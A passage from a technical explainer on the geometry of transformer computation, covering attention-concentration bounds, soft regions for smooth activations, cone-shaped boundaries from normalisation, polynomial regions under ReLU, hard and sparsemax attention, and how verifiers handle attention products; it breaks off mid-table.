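For 1,000 keys, the factor that multiplies $D$ depends on the scaled margin as follows:

| $\delta/\tau$ | Factor $(N-1)e^{-\delta/\tau}$ | Most attention that can go to other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 98% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.045 | 4.3% |
| 12 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The bound is useless when its factor is above 1, because the output is an average of the values and is never farther than $D$ from $v_i$. The factor drops below 1 only when the scaled margin exceeds 6.9 for 1,000 keys, or 11.5 for 100,000 keys.

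The paper also bounds the slope of the output by $2DK/\tau$ times the same factor, where $K$ is the largest distance between the winner's key and another key. The slope needs a separate bound because a function can stay close to a constant and still be steep. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the other scores lie exactly $\delta$ below the highest. If one scaled score is 3 below the highest and the other 998 are 15 below, the highest-scoring position gets 95% of the attention, although the factor is still 50.

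Near a boundary, where the margin is small, *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) gives a more useful description. If two scores are close and the rest are far below, the output is approximately a blend of the two values, with weights that depend on the scaled difference $\delta/\tau$ between the top two scores:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^{-\delta/\tau}}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}}.$$

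At the boundary, each of the two values gets half the weight. When their scaled scores differ by 3, the weights are about 95% and 5%. Softmax therefore turns the jump of hard attention into a smooth S-shaped change, which happens mostly as the scaled score difference goes from −3 to 3.

Rounding in computer arithmetic can turn this smooth change back into a jump. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which collects hand-built transformer constructions, multiplies the queries by a number large enough that the attention weights on all lower-scoring positions round to zero. Softmax then equals hard attention exactly. In 32-bit arithmetic, this requires the top score to exceed the others by about 104 after scaling.

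### How concentrated is attention in trained models?

Measurements in trained models suggest that attention is usually too spread out for the bound to help. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) reports that LLaMA-3.1-8B puts 70.8% of its attention on the first token of a text, averaged over layers, heads and positions. Researchers call a token that draws this much attention regardless of its content an attention sink. The paper lists identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a mistake.

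If a head gives 70.8% of its attention to the highest-scoring token in a context of 1,000 tokens, and the other 999 share the rest equally, the scaled margin is 7.8 and the factor is 0.41. If one other token takes nearly all the rest, the margin is 0.9 and the factor is about 412. The bound is therefore weak at best for such a head, though 70.8% is an average and some heads may be much sharper.

Hard attention is an even worse substitute in these heads than the percentages suggest, because sink tokens have small value vectors. Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculate that the first token supplies only 14.2% of the attention layers' output, measured along the direction of that output. If the sink has the highest attention score, hard attention copies its small vector and discards the tokens that supply most of the output.

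The blending also seems useful because it lets a head bring its output close to zero. The sink's value vectors point slightly against those of the other tokens, so mixing them can cancel most of the output. For example, if the sink has the value −0.2 and all other tokens have the value 1, the output is zero when the sink gets five sixths of the attention. Hard attention to the sink would return −0.2. When the researchers shrank the sink's value vectors towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse.

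Attention is fairly spread out among the remaining tokens. Its entropy without the first token is 2.61, about what it would be if 14 tokens received equal attention. *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (2025) examined contexts of about 100,000 keys, setting aside the first token and the latest 2,047. In most heads, the 256 highest-scoring keys received most of the remaining attention, though it was spread more evenly in the first layer. A program can save time by skipping most keys when attention is this sparse, but 256 keys is still far from attention to a single key.

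*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences have more concentrated attention at every test length. Long-context models may therefore come closer to hard attention, but a longer context also raises $N$, which increases the margin the bound requires.

None of these papers reports score margins, but a researcher who can run the model doesn't need them, because the recorded attention weights give a better bound. If the highest-scoring position has weight $p$, the attention output is at most $(1-p)D$ from that position's value vector.

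### Soft regions for smooth activations

Many transformers use smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish instead of ReLU. A neuron with a smooth activation is never completely on or off, so it has no spline code in the strict sense. Black and colleagues suggest using a "probabilistic" code for such networks, based on Balestriero and Baraniuk's *From Hard to Soft* (2018).

A ReLU neuron with weighted sum $u$ outputs the larger of two affine functions, 0 and $u$. Balestriero and Baraniuk treat the two regions as overlapping clusters of inputs, each with a Gaussian distribution, and calculate the probability that an input belongs to each. ReLU picks the more likely region. The soft version uses both maps, weighted by their probabilities:

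$$(1-p)\cdot 0+p\cdot u=\frac{u}{1+e^{-\eta u}},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta u}}.$$

This is the Swish function. $\eta$, which the paper writes as $\beta/(1-\beta)$, sets how sharp the assignment is. At $\beta=\tfrac12$ the probabilities are those of the Gaussian model. As $\beta$ approaches 1, Swish approaches ReLU. At $\beta=0$ both regions always have equal weight, which gives the linear function $u/2$.

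GELU multiplies $u$ by a slightly different S-shaped curve, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. GELU stays within about 0.02 of Swish with $\eta=1.702$, so the soft-region description also applies to it approximately.

Swish has the same formula as an attention head with two positions whose scores are 0 and $\eta u$ and whose values are 0 and $u$. It therefore falls short of ReLU by at most about $0.28/\eta$, the same limit that applies to how far the softmax average of two scores falls short of the larger score.

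An input's probabilities define a blended affine map, with slope $p$ in terms of $u$. The map gives the right output at that input, but its slope is not the slope of the function, as these values for $\eta=1$ show:

| $u$ | Probability of "on" (slope of the blended map) | Output | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
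| 5 | 0.993 | 4.97 | 1.03 |

The true slope differs because the probability changes along with $u$. The blended map is thus another frozen map, like the detached Jacobian.

The soft code includes the distance from the boundary, which an on/off code leaves out. A neuron at $u=5$ behaves almost like a ReLU neuron, but one at $u=0.1$ does not. If every neuron in a layer were far from its boundary, the layer would be nearly affine around that input, but this is unlikely in a wide layer. For example, if 1% of 10,000 neurons are close to their boundaries, the input is near 100 boundaries.

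It is also hard to assign a probability to a whole spline code. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that the code's probability is the product of the neurons' probabilities if the neurons' weight vectors are all at right angles to each other. A typical transformer MLP cannot meet this condition, because it has more neurons than its input has dimensions.

### Why gated layers are not piecewise linear

In a gated SwiGLU layer, each neuron computes $\mathrm{Swish}(w\cdot x)\,(z\cdot x)$, with two learned weight vectors $w$ and $z$. Replacing Swish with a ReLU sharpens the boundary but doesn't make the neuron piecewise linear. Take $w=(1,0)$ and $z=(0,1)$, which gives

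$$\max(0,\,x_1)\;x_2.$$

The boundary is the straight line $x_1=0$. The output is zero to its left and $x_1x_2$ to its right. The neuron is not affine on the right side, because it outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 9 at (3, 3) but 4 at the midpoint (2, 2), where an affine function would output 5.

If the gate were always exactly 0 or 1, the output would again be piecewise affine, but it would jump at the boundary, in this example from 0 to $x_2$.

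The products also curve the boundaries of later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes this output as input and turns on when it exceeds 1. Its boundary is the curve $x_1x_2=1$ in the upper right quadrant. This is one branch of the hyperbola from the two-token gate, but here $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong to the same token. A model with gated layers therefore has curved boundaries even without attention, and each further gated layer can double the degree of the polynomials.

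### How normalisation turns planes into cones

Now let a ReLU neuron read a normalised vector, $x/\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of $x$. The neuron is on when $w\cdot x/\lVert x\rVert+b>0$. Multiplying by the length, which is positive, shows that it switches where

$$w\cdot x=-b\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

If $b=0$, this is $w\cdot x=0$, a flat plane through the origin. Otherwise we can write $w\cdot x$ as $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$, and the length of $x$ cancels:

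$$\cos\theta=-\frac{b}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The boundary is the set of all vectors at one fixed angle to $w$, and these vectors form a cone around $w$ with its tip at the origin. If $|b|$ is larger than $\lVert w\rVert$, no angle satisfies the equation and the neuron never switches.

For example, with $w=(1,0,0)$ and $b=-0.5$, the neuron is on inside the cone of points within 60 degrees of $w$. The off region outside the cone is not convex. The points (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0) are both off, because their normalised first entries are about 0.45, but their midpoint (1, 0, 0) has a normalised first entry of 1 and is on.

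Real normalisation layers differ from this in ways that mostly do not matter here. RMSNorm, a common variant, also multiplies by a constant, and layer normalisation first subtracts the mean, which is a linear step. The learned scale can be combined with $w$. But the learned shift in layer normalisation acts as a bias, so it can curve the boundary of a neuron that has no bias of its own. To avoid dividing by zero, most implementations also add a tiny constant inside the square root, which rounds off the cone's tip.

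The map between the boundaries is not affine in either case. Doubling $x$ leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the neuron's output stays the same. An affine map with this property throughout a region would be constant there, but the neuron's output changes with the direction of $x$. For example, with $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$, the outputs at (1, 0) and (1, 2) are 1 and 0.447. An affine map would output their average, 0.724, at the midpoint, but the neuron outputs 0.707.

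Normalisation also limits how sharp attention can be. If the query is a linear function of $x$, doubling $x$ doubles every score margin and brings softmax closer to hard attention. With normalisation, the margins depend only on the direction of $x$, so doubling it has no effect. The division step scales all of a query's scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which position scores highest. But a query bias or a learned shift adds a different amount to each key's score, and the boundaries between attention cells can then also become cones.

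### Does normalisation favour directions over polytopes?

In an online discussion, a reader raised normalisation as an objection to Black and colleagues' 2022 proposal. A transformer rescales the residual vector at the input to each layer. This doesn't affect a feature represented by a direction, but it might affect one represented by a polytope, because rescaling could move the vector into a different polytope. The scaling factor also depends on all the features present, so it would be hard to control. The reader asked whether normalisation should strongly favour representing features as directions.

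The researchers replied that this seemed reasonable, but that a network could have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. They wrote that polytopes are essentially directions if every boundary passes through the origin, but that each layer is still nonlinear, which an explanation probably has to account for. They had not thought much about normalisation. The reader answered that the directions view does not assume a linear network, since a nonlinear layer can map meaningful directions to new ones.

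The cone formula implies that rescaling the residual vector never changes which neurons are on in the layer that takes it as input, even if the neurons have biases. The regions in the residual stream are therefore sets of directions, and that layer cannot distinguish two features that differ only in the vector's length. Scaling could change the prediction in the cougar experiment because the image classifier used batch normalisation, which divides by constants after training.

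But a set of directions can be very wide. For example, the upper right quadrant of the plane has boundaries that pass through the origin, and it contains both (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), which are almost at right angles. Normalisation rules out features that depend only on length, which is much weaker than showing that each feature has its own direction.

Models may be able to keep length information. The reader mentioned that some GPT-2 models seem to have one direction with a very large magnitude, which might make this possible. Suppose one entry of the vector is always 10 and another holds a feature. When the feature grows from 1 to 2, the vector's length only grows from 10.05 to 10.20, so the normalised feature nearly doubles, from 0.0995 to 0.196. Because the divisor is almost constant, the cone is nearly a flat plane among such vectors, and this plane need not pass through the origin.

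### Removing normalisation from trained models

Another approach is to remove normalisation from a trained model and see whether the model still works. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) did this for the smallest GPT-2 model, using 500 million tokens of further training. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

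Researchers replaced the divisor in each normalisation layer with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, which makes the layer affine. Removing all the normalisation layers at once damaged the models irreparably, so the researchers removed one at a time and let the model recover after each removal. They also added a training penalty that kept the spread of each vector's entries similar across token positions.

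The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. On filtered test data, their loss (the average error in predicting the next token) was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model of the same size, and longer training did not close the gap. The largest model failed badly on a few unusual sequences in the unfiltered data. These raised its average loss there from 2.4 to 130 but barely changed the median.

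The edited models also show how much error frozen norms can cause. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, contributes directly to the model's score for a token, and it holds the final divisor constant. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the effect of removing each head's output. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original small GPT-2 and zero in the version without normalisation.

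An error this large is possible even if the divisor barely changes, because the divisor rescales the whole vector. Suppose a head adds 0.1 to a token's score of 20, and removing the head's output shortens the vector by 0.5%. The remaining 19.9 is then divided by a number 0.5% smaller, which brings it back to 20, so the head's real effect is zero even though the estimate with a frozen divisor is 0.1.

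Removing normalisation didn't noticeably improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing an activation inside the model. The edited models still contain attention and smooth GELU neurons, which probably cause most of that method's error. These components also keep the models from being piecewise linear.

These models don't settle the 2022 question either. Vector length can now affect which neurons are on, but the models first learned their features with normalisation, and the training penalty discouraged differences in length between tokens. A model trained without normalisation from the start would be a better test, but so far researchers have mostly trained small ones.

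## What do regions look like when all tokens vary together?

Two simplified kinds of transformer divide the joint input space, where every token's vector can vary, into exact regions. With ReLU attention, the model computes a polynomial in each region. With hard attention and ordinary ReLU MLP layers, it computes an affine map in each region, at any depth. Both kinds of region are semialgebraic, so their boundaries can be curved. Both descriptions leave out normalisation.

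### How the degree grows with ReLU attention

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, so $x_1^2x_2$ has degree 3. Lai and colleagues call a continuous function a spline of degree $k$ if polynomials of degree at most $k$ define both its regions and its values inside them. Their proof uses two rules. Feeding a spline of degree $k$ into one of degree $k'$ gives a spline of degree at most $kk'$, and multiplying the two gives one of degree at most $k+k'$.

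The first rule comes from substitution. Within each of its regions, the inner spline outputs polynomials of degree at most $k$. Each term of the outer spline multiplies at most $k'$ of them, so the result has degree at most $kk'$. We substitute into the outer spline's boundary polynomials in the same way. Because the inner spline has a different polynomial in each region, each outer boundary yields one new boundary polynomial per inner region. For the second rule, we cut the space finely enough that both splines are polynomials on every piece, and then multiply them.

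Composing layers multiplies their degrees. Every layer of a ReLU network has degree 1, so the network stays piecewise linear at any depth. In an attention head, queries, keys and values have degree 1, and a score has degree 2 because it multiplies a query by a key. Applying ReLU to the score leaves the degree at 2, and multiplying by the value raises it to 3. The MLP layer doesn't change the degree. The next block takes inputs of degree 3 and so reaches degree 9, and $t$ blocks reach at most $3^t$.

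The two-token gate shows what these polynomials look like. Let position 1 have the key $(x_1,1)$ and position 2 the query $(x_2,-1)$, with the constants coming from biases. The score is $x_1x_2-1$, so the ReLU turns it into the gate with the hyperbola boundary. If the value is $x_1$, and we leave out the position's attention to itself, the head adds this to position 2:

$$\max(0,\,x_1x_2-1)\,x_1=\begin{cases}x_1^2x_2-x_1 & \text{if } x_1x_2>1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

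At (2, 1), the score is 1 and the head adds 2, which matches 4 − 2 from the polynomial.

Suppose a neuron at position 2 then switches on when the updated vector exceeds 1. Substituting once for each region of the gate gives two boundary polynomials. Where the gate is off, the boundary is $x_2-1=0$. Where it is on, the boundary is $x_1^2x_2+x_2-x_1-1=0$, or

$$x_2=\frac{1+x_1}{1+x_1^2}.$$

The neuron's boundary is horizontal at $x_2=1$ until it meets the hyperbola at (1, 1). It bends there, as it would in a ReLU network, but then continues as a curve, falling to $x_2=0.6$ at $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0.4$ at $x_1=3$. The signs of the three polynomials identify the region containing any input, so they serve as a spline code.

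The limit $3^t$ is 531,441 for 12 blocks, the depth of the smallest GPT-2 model, and about $1.9\times10^{15}$ for 32 blocks. Actual degrees can be lower. For example, if we apply the same head again, position 1 still holds $x_1$, so the new score has degree 4 and the output has degree 5, below the limit of 9.

Even a single block produces unwieldy polynomials. For three tokens with 640 entries each, an affine function has 1,921 coefficients, while a cubic polynomial can have about 1.18 billion. Lai and colleagues point out that neural networks avoid needing so many coefficients by composing simple functions instead of adding up terms. Expanding the composition into one polynomial per region would give a description much larger than the model, so the formula is more useful for reasoning about boundaries than for reading.

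Lai and colleagues cite experiments on language and vision tasks in which replacing softmax with ReLU in attention caused no noticeable loss of performance. A useful model with exactly these regions may therefore be possible, if it can also work without normalisation.

### Can a transformer compute every spline?

The converse question is whether every continuous function made of polynomial pieces is a ReLU transformer. Lai and colleagues show how a transformer can multiply two numbers:

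$$x\max(0,y)-x\max(0,-y)=xy.$$

Attention heads compute the two terms and an MLP layer subtracts them. Repeating this about $\log_2 s$ times produces all products of up to $s$ input entries. A final MLP can then compute any continuous piecewise linear function of these products. This construction covers every function built from the inputs and constants using addition, multiplication and maxima.

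Under the Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture, which grew out of 1956 work by Garrett Birkhoff and Richard Pierce, every continuous piecewise polynomial function on semialgebraic regions has this form. The conjecture was still open beyond two dimensions in 2024, so Lai and colleagues had to assume it to prove the converse.

The Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is true for flat-sided regions but false in general. *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is true for splines* (Lai and Lim, 2025) proves the flat-sided case for polynomials of any degree in any number of dimensions. *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (Lai, Lim and Ren, 2026) gives counterexamples with curved regions, found with a system of AI agents built on GPT and Claude models. The proof checker Lean confirmed the counterexamples in 5, 6, 7, 30 and 72 dimensions.

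The 30-dimensional counterexample takes two symmetric 5 × 5 matrices $X$ and $Y$, which have 15 free entries each. Let $P=XY$, and let $h$ be the smallest of the 40 numbers $P_{ii}\pm4P_{ij}$ with $i\ne j$. The function is

$$f(X,Y)=\begin{cases}h & \text{if } h>0 \text{ and } \det X>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When $h$ is positive, each diagonal entry of $P$ is more than four times as large in absolute value as any other entry in its row, so it is larger than the other four combined. Any matrix with this property is invertible, so $\det X$ can't be zero. The determinant therefore can't change sign while $h$ stays positive, and $f$ has no jump.

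The pieces of $f$ have degree 2, but $\det X$ has degree 5. Suppose a formula made of sums, products and maxima computed $f$. Doubling the input multiplies $f$ by four, so we can zoom in on the origin without changing its shape, and all terms of degree 3 or more fade away. The signs of finitely many polynomials of degree at most 2 would then have to determine where $f$ is positive. To see why they can't, take

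$$X=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,1,\,0.01,\,0.01,\,\pm0.1),\qquad Y=\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,0.01,\,1,\,1,\,\pm0.1),$$

with the same sign in both matrices. For either sign, $XY$ is 0.01 times the identity, so $h=0.01$. But $f$ is 0.01 for the plus sign and 0 for the minus sign. A polynomial that depends only on $XY$ cannot tell the two inputs apart. Other polynomials can, such as the last entry of $X$, but for any finite list of degree at most 2 there is a similar pair of inputs on which every polynomial in the list has matching signs.

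A counterexample in five dimensions also works in higher dimensions, because the function need not depend on the extra variables. The question remains open only in dimensions three and four, and a transformer's joint input space usually has thousands of dimensions. ReLU transformers without normalisation can therefore compute every spline with flat-sided regions, but only some with curved regions, including the gate.

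This limit applies only to exact computation. On a bounded set, a ReLU transformer can exactly compute a piecewise linear function that is as close to $f$ as we like. The counterexample also doesn't affect the original direction, that every ReLU transformer without normalisation has semialgebraic regions with a polynomial in each. This is the direction that matters for interpreting a trained model.

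### Hard attention keeps one matrix per region

ReLU attention raises the degree because it multiplies the values by the scores. Hard attention uses the scores only to choose a position, so the output of a hard-attention model with ordinary ReLU MLP layers and no normalisation stays affine in every region. We can prove this one layer at a time.

Before the first layer, each position's vector is an affine function of the joint input. Suppose this still holds inside some region after a few layers. Queries, keys and values are then affine too, and each score is at most quadratic because it is a product of two affine functions. Comparing scores divides the region into pieces along quadratic surfaces. Within each piece, each head always copies its value from one position, and that value is affine. The weighted sums of the MLP neurons are therefore affine as well, so the neurons divide the piece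 along hyperplanes. The output is affine on each side, so the same argument applies to the next layer.

The map inside a region therefore has degree 1, and the region's boundaries have degree at most 2, however many layers the model has. The boundaries can also all be flat, as they are in the hard-attention networks that Gu and colleagues constructed.

In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) use a closely related argument, but they fix the inputs and vary the weights. They describe hard attention as a "discrete switch". Once the score rankings and neuron states are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights. Its degree grows in proportion to the depth because every layer multiplies by new weights. When the inputs vary instead, the weights are constants, so the degree stays at 1. Their treatment of ties also applies when the inputs vary. If two positions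 tie throughout a region and the head averages their values, the result is still affine.

For an example, let a text begin with a fixed token that always gets a score of 1 and has the value 0. Two varying tokens follow. The second gives the first a score of $x_1x_2$ and copies its value $x_1$ if that score is higher. Again leaving out self-attention, the second token's vector becomes

$$y=\begin{cases}x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_1x_2>1,\\ x_2 & \text{if } x_1x_2<1.\end{cases}$$

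Adding the neuron $\max(0,y-3)$ divides the plane into five pieces:

| Piece | Output of the neuron |
|---|---|
| upper right branch of $x_1x_2>1$, with $x_1+x_2>3$ | $x_1+x_2-3$ |
| upper right branch of $x_1x_2>1$, with $x_1+x_2<3$ | 0 |
| lower left branch of $x_1x_2>1$ | 0 |
| $x_1x_2<1$, with $x_2>3$ | $x_2-3$ |
| $x_1x_2<1$, with $x_2<3$ | 0 |

The straight boundaries come from the neuron and the hyperbola from attention. The output jumps at the hyperbola. For example, near (4, 0.25), $y$ jumps from 0.25 to 4.25, so the neuron's output rises from 0 to 1.25. If a later head computes a score by multiplying $y$ by $x_1$, the score in the upper right branch is $x_1^2+x_1x_2$, which is still quadratic, whereas the corresponding score with ReLU attention had degree 4.

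The argument would fail for a gated MLP layer. It would also fail with normalisation, but the regions would remain semialgebraic. In the earlier example of a neuron after normalisation, the boundary was a cone around the first axis, and the neuron is on for a vector $v$ when $v_1>0.5\lVert v\rVert$. Squaring removes the root and gives two polynomial conditions, $v_1>0$ and $3v_1^2>v_2^2+v_3^2$. For longer formulas, we can treat each norm as a new variable $r$ with $r>0$ and $r^2=\lVert v\rVert^2$. The argument fails only for the map inside the region, which is no longer affine or polynomial because it divides by $r$.

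### Sparsemax lies between the two

Sparsemax attention is continuous, and it also has some regions with affine maps. *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity* (2020) gives its weights in the form

$$p_i=\max(s_i-\tau,\,0),$$

where $s_i$ is the score and $\tau$ is the one number that makes the weights sum to 1. The positions with positive weight, called the support, are always the highest-scoring ones. If there are $k$ of them, $\tau$ is the sum of their scores minus 1, divided by $k$.

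For scores of 1, 0.4 and −0.5, sparsemax gives nonzero weight only to the first two positions, which form the support. The threshold is $\tau=(1.4-1)/2=0.2$, and the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Raising the first score by 0.1 moves $\tau$ to 0.25 and the weights to 0.85, 0.15 and 0. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) shows that the derivatives of the weights depend only on the support, so the weights are affine in the scores until a position enters or leaves it.

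As with ReLU attention, the scores are quadratic in the tokens, so the weights are quadratic too, and multiplying by the values makes the output cubic. But when the top score exceeds every other score by at least 1, only that position has nonzero weight. Its weight is exactly 1, so the head copies that position's value, which is affine in the tokens, just as hard attention would.

We compare the three kinds of attention on the same two tokens. For hard attention and sparsemax, the scores are $x_1x_2$ and 1, and the values are $x_1$ and 0. ReLU attention uses the gate from before.

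| Attention | Output of the head | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 if $x_1x_2<1$; $x_1$ if $x_1x_2>1$ | no |
| Sparsemax | 0 if $x_1x_2\le0$; $\tfrac12x_1^2x_2$ if $0<x_1x_2<2$; $x_1$ if $x_1x_2\ge2$ | yes |
| ReLU | 0 if $x_1x_2\le1$; $x_1^2x_2-x_1$ if $x_1x_2>1$ | yes |

Sparsemax replaces the jump of hard attention with a band between two boundaries in which the output is cubic. In a deep model without normalisation, the overall map is affine wherever every head puts all its weight on one position. Elsewhere the map's degree can grow, up to the same limit of $3^t$. The share of real text that falls into the affine regions depends on how concentrated the trained heads' attention is, so a researcher would have to measure it.

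### Counting curved regions

The formula for hyperplanes in general position doesn't apply to curved boundaries. Algebraic geometry offers a bound by Hugh Warren from 1968 instead. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, $m$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $n$ variables, with $m\ge n$, have at most

$$2\left(\frac{2emD}{n}\right)^n$$

combinations of signs, where $e\approx2.718$.

For ten quadratic polynomials in two variables, the bound is about 5,900, but ten ellipses cut the plane into at most 182 parts. The first ellipse makes two parts, and each new one crosses every earlier ellipse at most four times and adds at most one part per crossing, so the 45 pairs of ellipses give a maximum of 2 + 4 × 45. The bound is also loose for lines, giving about 1,480 for ten lines when the true maximum is 56. It still grows at the right rate. In a fixed dimension $n$, it rises with the $n$th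 power of the number of polynomials, as it does for hyperplanes, and replacing linear polynomials with quadratics only multiplies it by $2^n$.

The same combination of signs can also occur in several separate regions, like the two branches where the gate is on. Lai and Lim use a related bound on the number of separate regions. For fixed $n$, this bound grows like $(mD)^n$.

For a single head of hard attention, Warren's bound over the joint input space is higher than a direct count of selection patterns, because the space has so many variables. With a causal mask, position $i$ can select one of $i$ positions, so a head reading 100 tokens has at most $100!$ selection patterns, about $10^{158}$.

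The bound is much more useful on a two-dimensional slice, such as the plane through three prompts of 100 tokens each. A first-layer head makes 166,650 comparisons between pairs of scores, and on the plane each one is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in two variables. The bound is then about $1.6\times10^{12}$, 146 orders of magnitude below $100!$. The true number of regions is probably far lower, since the bound includes the "ghost regions" that *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* avoids for fixed keys.

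Most work that uses these bounds is about learning. The VC dimension of a family of models is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Labelling $M$ inputs in all $2^M$ ways requires at least $2^M$ sign patterns, so a limit on the number of patterns also limits $M$. Yang and colleagues use this argument to show that hard-attention transformers with $W$ weights, $L$ layers and $T$ tokens have a VC dimension of at most order $LW\log(TW)$. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) uses Warren's bound to prove that a single attention layer with $k$ heads can compute at most $2^{O(kn^2)}$ of the $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits, whatever its precision or embedding size.

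Softmax generally puts exponentials into the boundary equations, so Warren's bound doesn't apply. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, therefore use a bound by Askold Khovanskii that allows exponentials. They remove divisions and square roots by adding variables, much like $r$ above, so their result also covers layer normalisation. In one version, they fix the trained weights and treat some of the token vectors as the adjustable parameters, which is close to studying the joint input space. The VC dimension for $n$ tokens is then at most of order $n^6$.

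For $q$ exponentials, Khovanskii's bound contains the factor $2^{q(q-1)/2}$. One causal head on ten tokens has 55 exponentials, one for each allowed query-key pair, so this factor is about $10^{447}$. Still, the theory behind the bound implies that the neuron boundaries of a softmax transformer with ReLU MLP layers divide the joint input space into finitely many connected pieces. These pieces are generally not semialgebraic, and the map inside them is not polynomial.

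### Is a given region empty?

Some sign combinations never occur, such as code 001 in the three-neuron layer. Linear programming can quickly test whether a flat-sided region is empty, but the same test is NP-hard when the inequalities are quadratic.

The difficulty is that simple inequalities can leave exponentially many separate pieces to search. For example, the conditions $0<x<1$ and $x(1-x)<0.01$ leave only two short intervals, one next to 0 and one next to 1. Imposing them on each of 100 variables leaves $2^{100}$ separate boxes, one for each string of 100 bits. Additional inequalities can encode a logic puzzle whose solution, if it has one, lies in one of the boxes. Exact methods exist for arbitrary polynomial inequalities, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and even a short prompt has thousands.

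Someone interpreting a model can often avoid the problem by starting from real text. Running the model on a prompt shows which positions the heads select and which neurons are on, and this combination must be possible because the prompt produced it. The emptiness test is needed to list all regions or to find which ones border a given region.

With hard attention, each boundary polynomial in a region becomes a quadratic in one variable along a straight line between two prompts, so the line crosses that surface at most twice unless it lies inside it. For the hyperbola gate, as $s$ runs from 0 to 1 along the line from (2, 0.4) to (0.4, 2), the product is $0.8+2.56s-2.56s^2$. The gate opens at $s\approx0.085$ and closes at $s\approx0.915$. With ReLU attention, the polynomial along the line can have degree $3^t$ after $t$ blocks and cross zero that many times.

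### Would these regions help an interpreter?

The main advantage of hard attention is that each region's matrix is exact for every input in that region, including inputs in which several tokens change at once, whereas a detached Jacobian is exact for only one prompt. If replacing "cat" with "dog" leaves every selected position and neuron state the same, the same matrix and offset give the model's output for both prompts. If a head switches positions, the difference between the two positions' scores shows which tokens caused the switch, information that frozen attention patterns leave out.

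Matching every neuron state is a strict requirement, however. A model with 32 layers and 10,000 neurons per layer has 32 million neuron states on a 100-token prompt, and changing one word will almost certainly flip some of them. Researchers interpreting the model would therefore need to work with groups of regions, as Black and colleagues suggested for polytopes.

Grouping neighbouring regions is riskier here than in a ReLU network, where neighbouring maps give the same output on their shared face. With hard attention, the maps on either side of a selection boundary can give very different outputs at the boundary, as in the jump from 0.25 to 4.25. Sparsemax and ReLU attention avoid the jump, but most of their regions don't have a single matrix. Averaging activations from one region is also unsafe with all three, because the region need not be convex and the average may fall outside it.

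These regions also describe the simplified model, and a softmax model whose heads spread their attention widely could compute something quite different. The matrices would be more reliable for a model trained from the start with hard attention or sparsemax, and without normalisation or gated layers.

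## How do verification tools cope with the products in attention?

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given set changes a model's answer. The set is usually a small box around a real input, such as all images whose pixels differ from the original by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier computes a lower bound, over the whole box, on the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the closest rival. If the bound is above zero, the model answers correctly everywhere in the box, and the verifier certifies the input. If the bound is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because either some input in the box changes the answer or the bound is too loose.

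Verifiers are the most developed software for analysing piecewise linear networks. They bound the network's output over a box of inputs without listing the linear regions, and split the box only when the bounds are too loose. This works well for ReLU neurons but less well for the products in attention.

### Splitting a ReLU and splitting a product

A verifier first computes the range that each neuron's weighted sum can take over the box. If the range excludes zero, the neuron stays on or stays off throughout the box and acts as a linear function. If the weighted sum $a$ can vary from −1 to 1, the verifier encloses the ReLU between straight lines, for instance $(a+1)/2$ above and 0 below. The upper line is 0.5 above the ReLU at $a=0$.

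Splitting the range at zero removes this error, because the neuron is linear in each half. With $m$ undecided neurons there are at most $2^m$ cases. The whole network is affine in each case, so linear programming can find the smallest margin exactly. Branch and bound, the standard search method, splits one neuron at a time and drops every case in which the bound is already above zero. The search always ends, though it can take very long.

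A product has no point at which a split makes it linear. Let $q$ be one entry of a query, with a range from −1 to 1, and $k$ the matching entry of a key, with a range from 0 to 2. The product $qk$ is one term of an attention score, and four planes bound it:

$$\max(-k,\;2q+k-2)\;\le\;qk\;\le\;\min(2q-k+2,\;k).$$

Each plane comes from multiplying two quantities that cannot be negative. For example, $k\ge0$ and $1-q\ge0$ give $k(1-q)\ge0$, which rearranges to $qk\le k$. In the same way, $(2-k)(1+q)\ge0$ gives $qk\le2q-k+2$. The upper planes compare with the product as follows:

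| $q$ | $k$ | Product $qk$ | Plane $2q-k+2$ | Plane $k$ |
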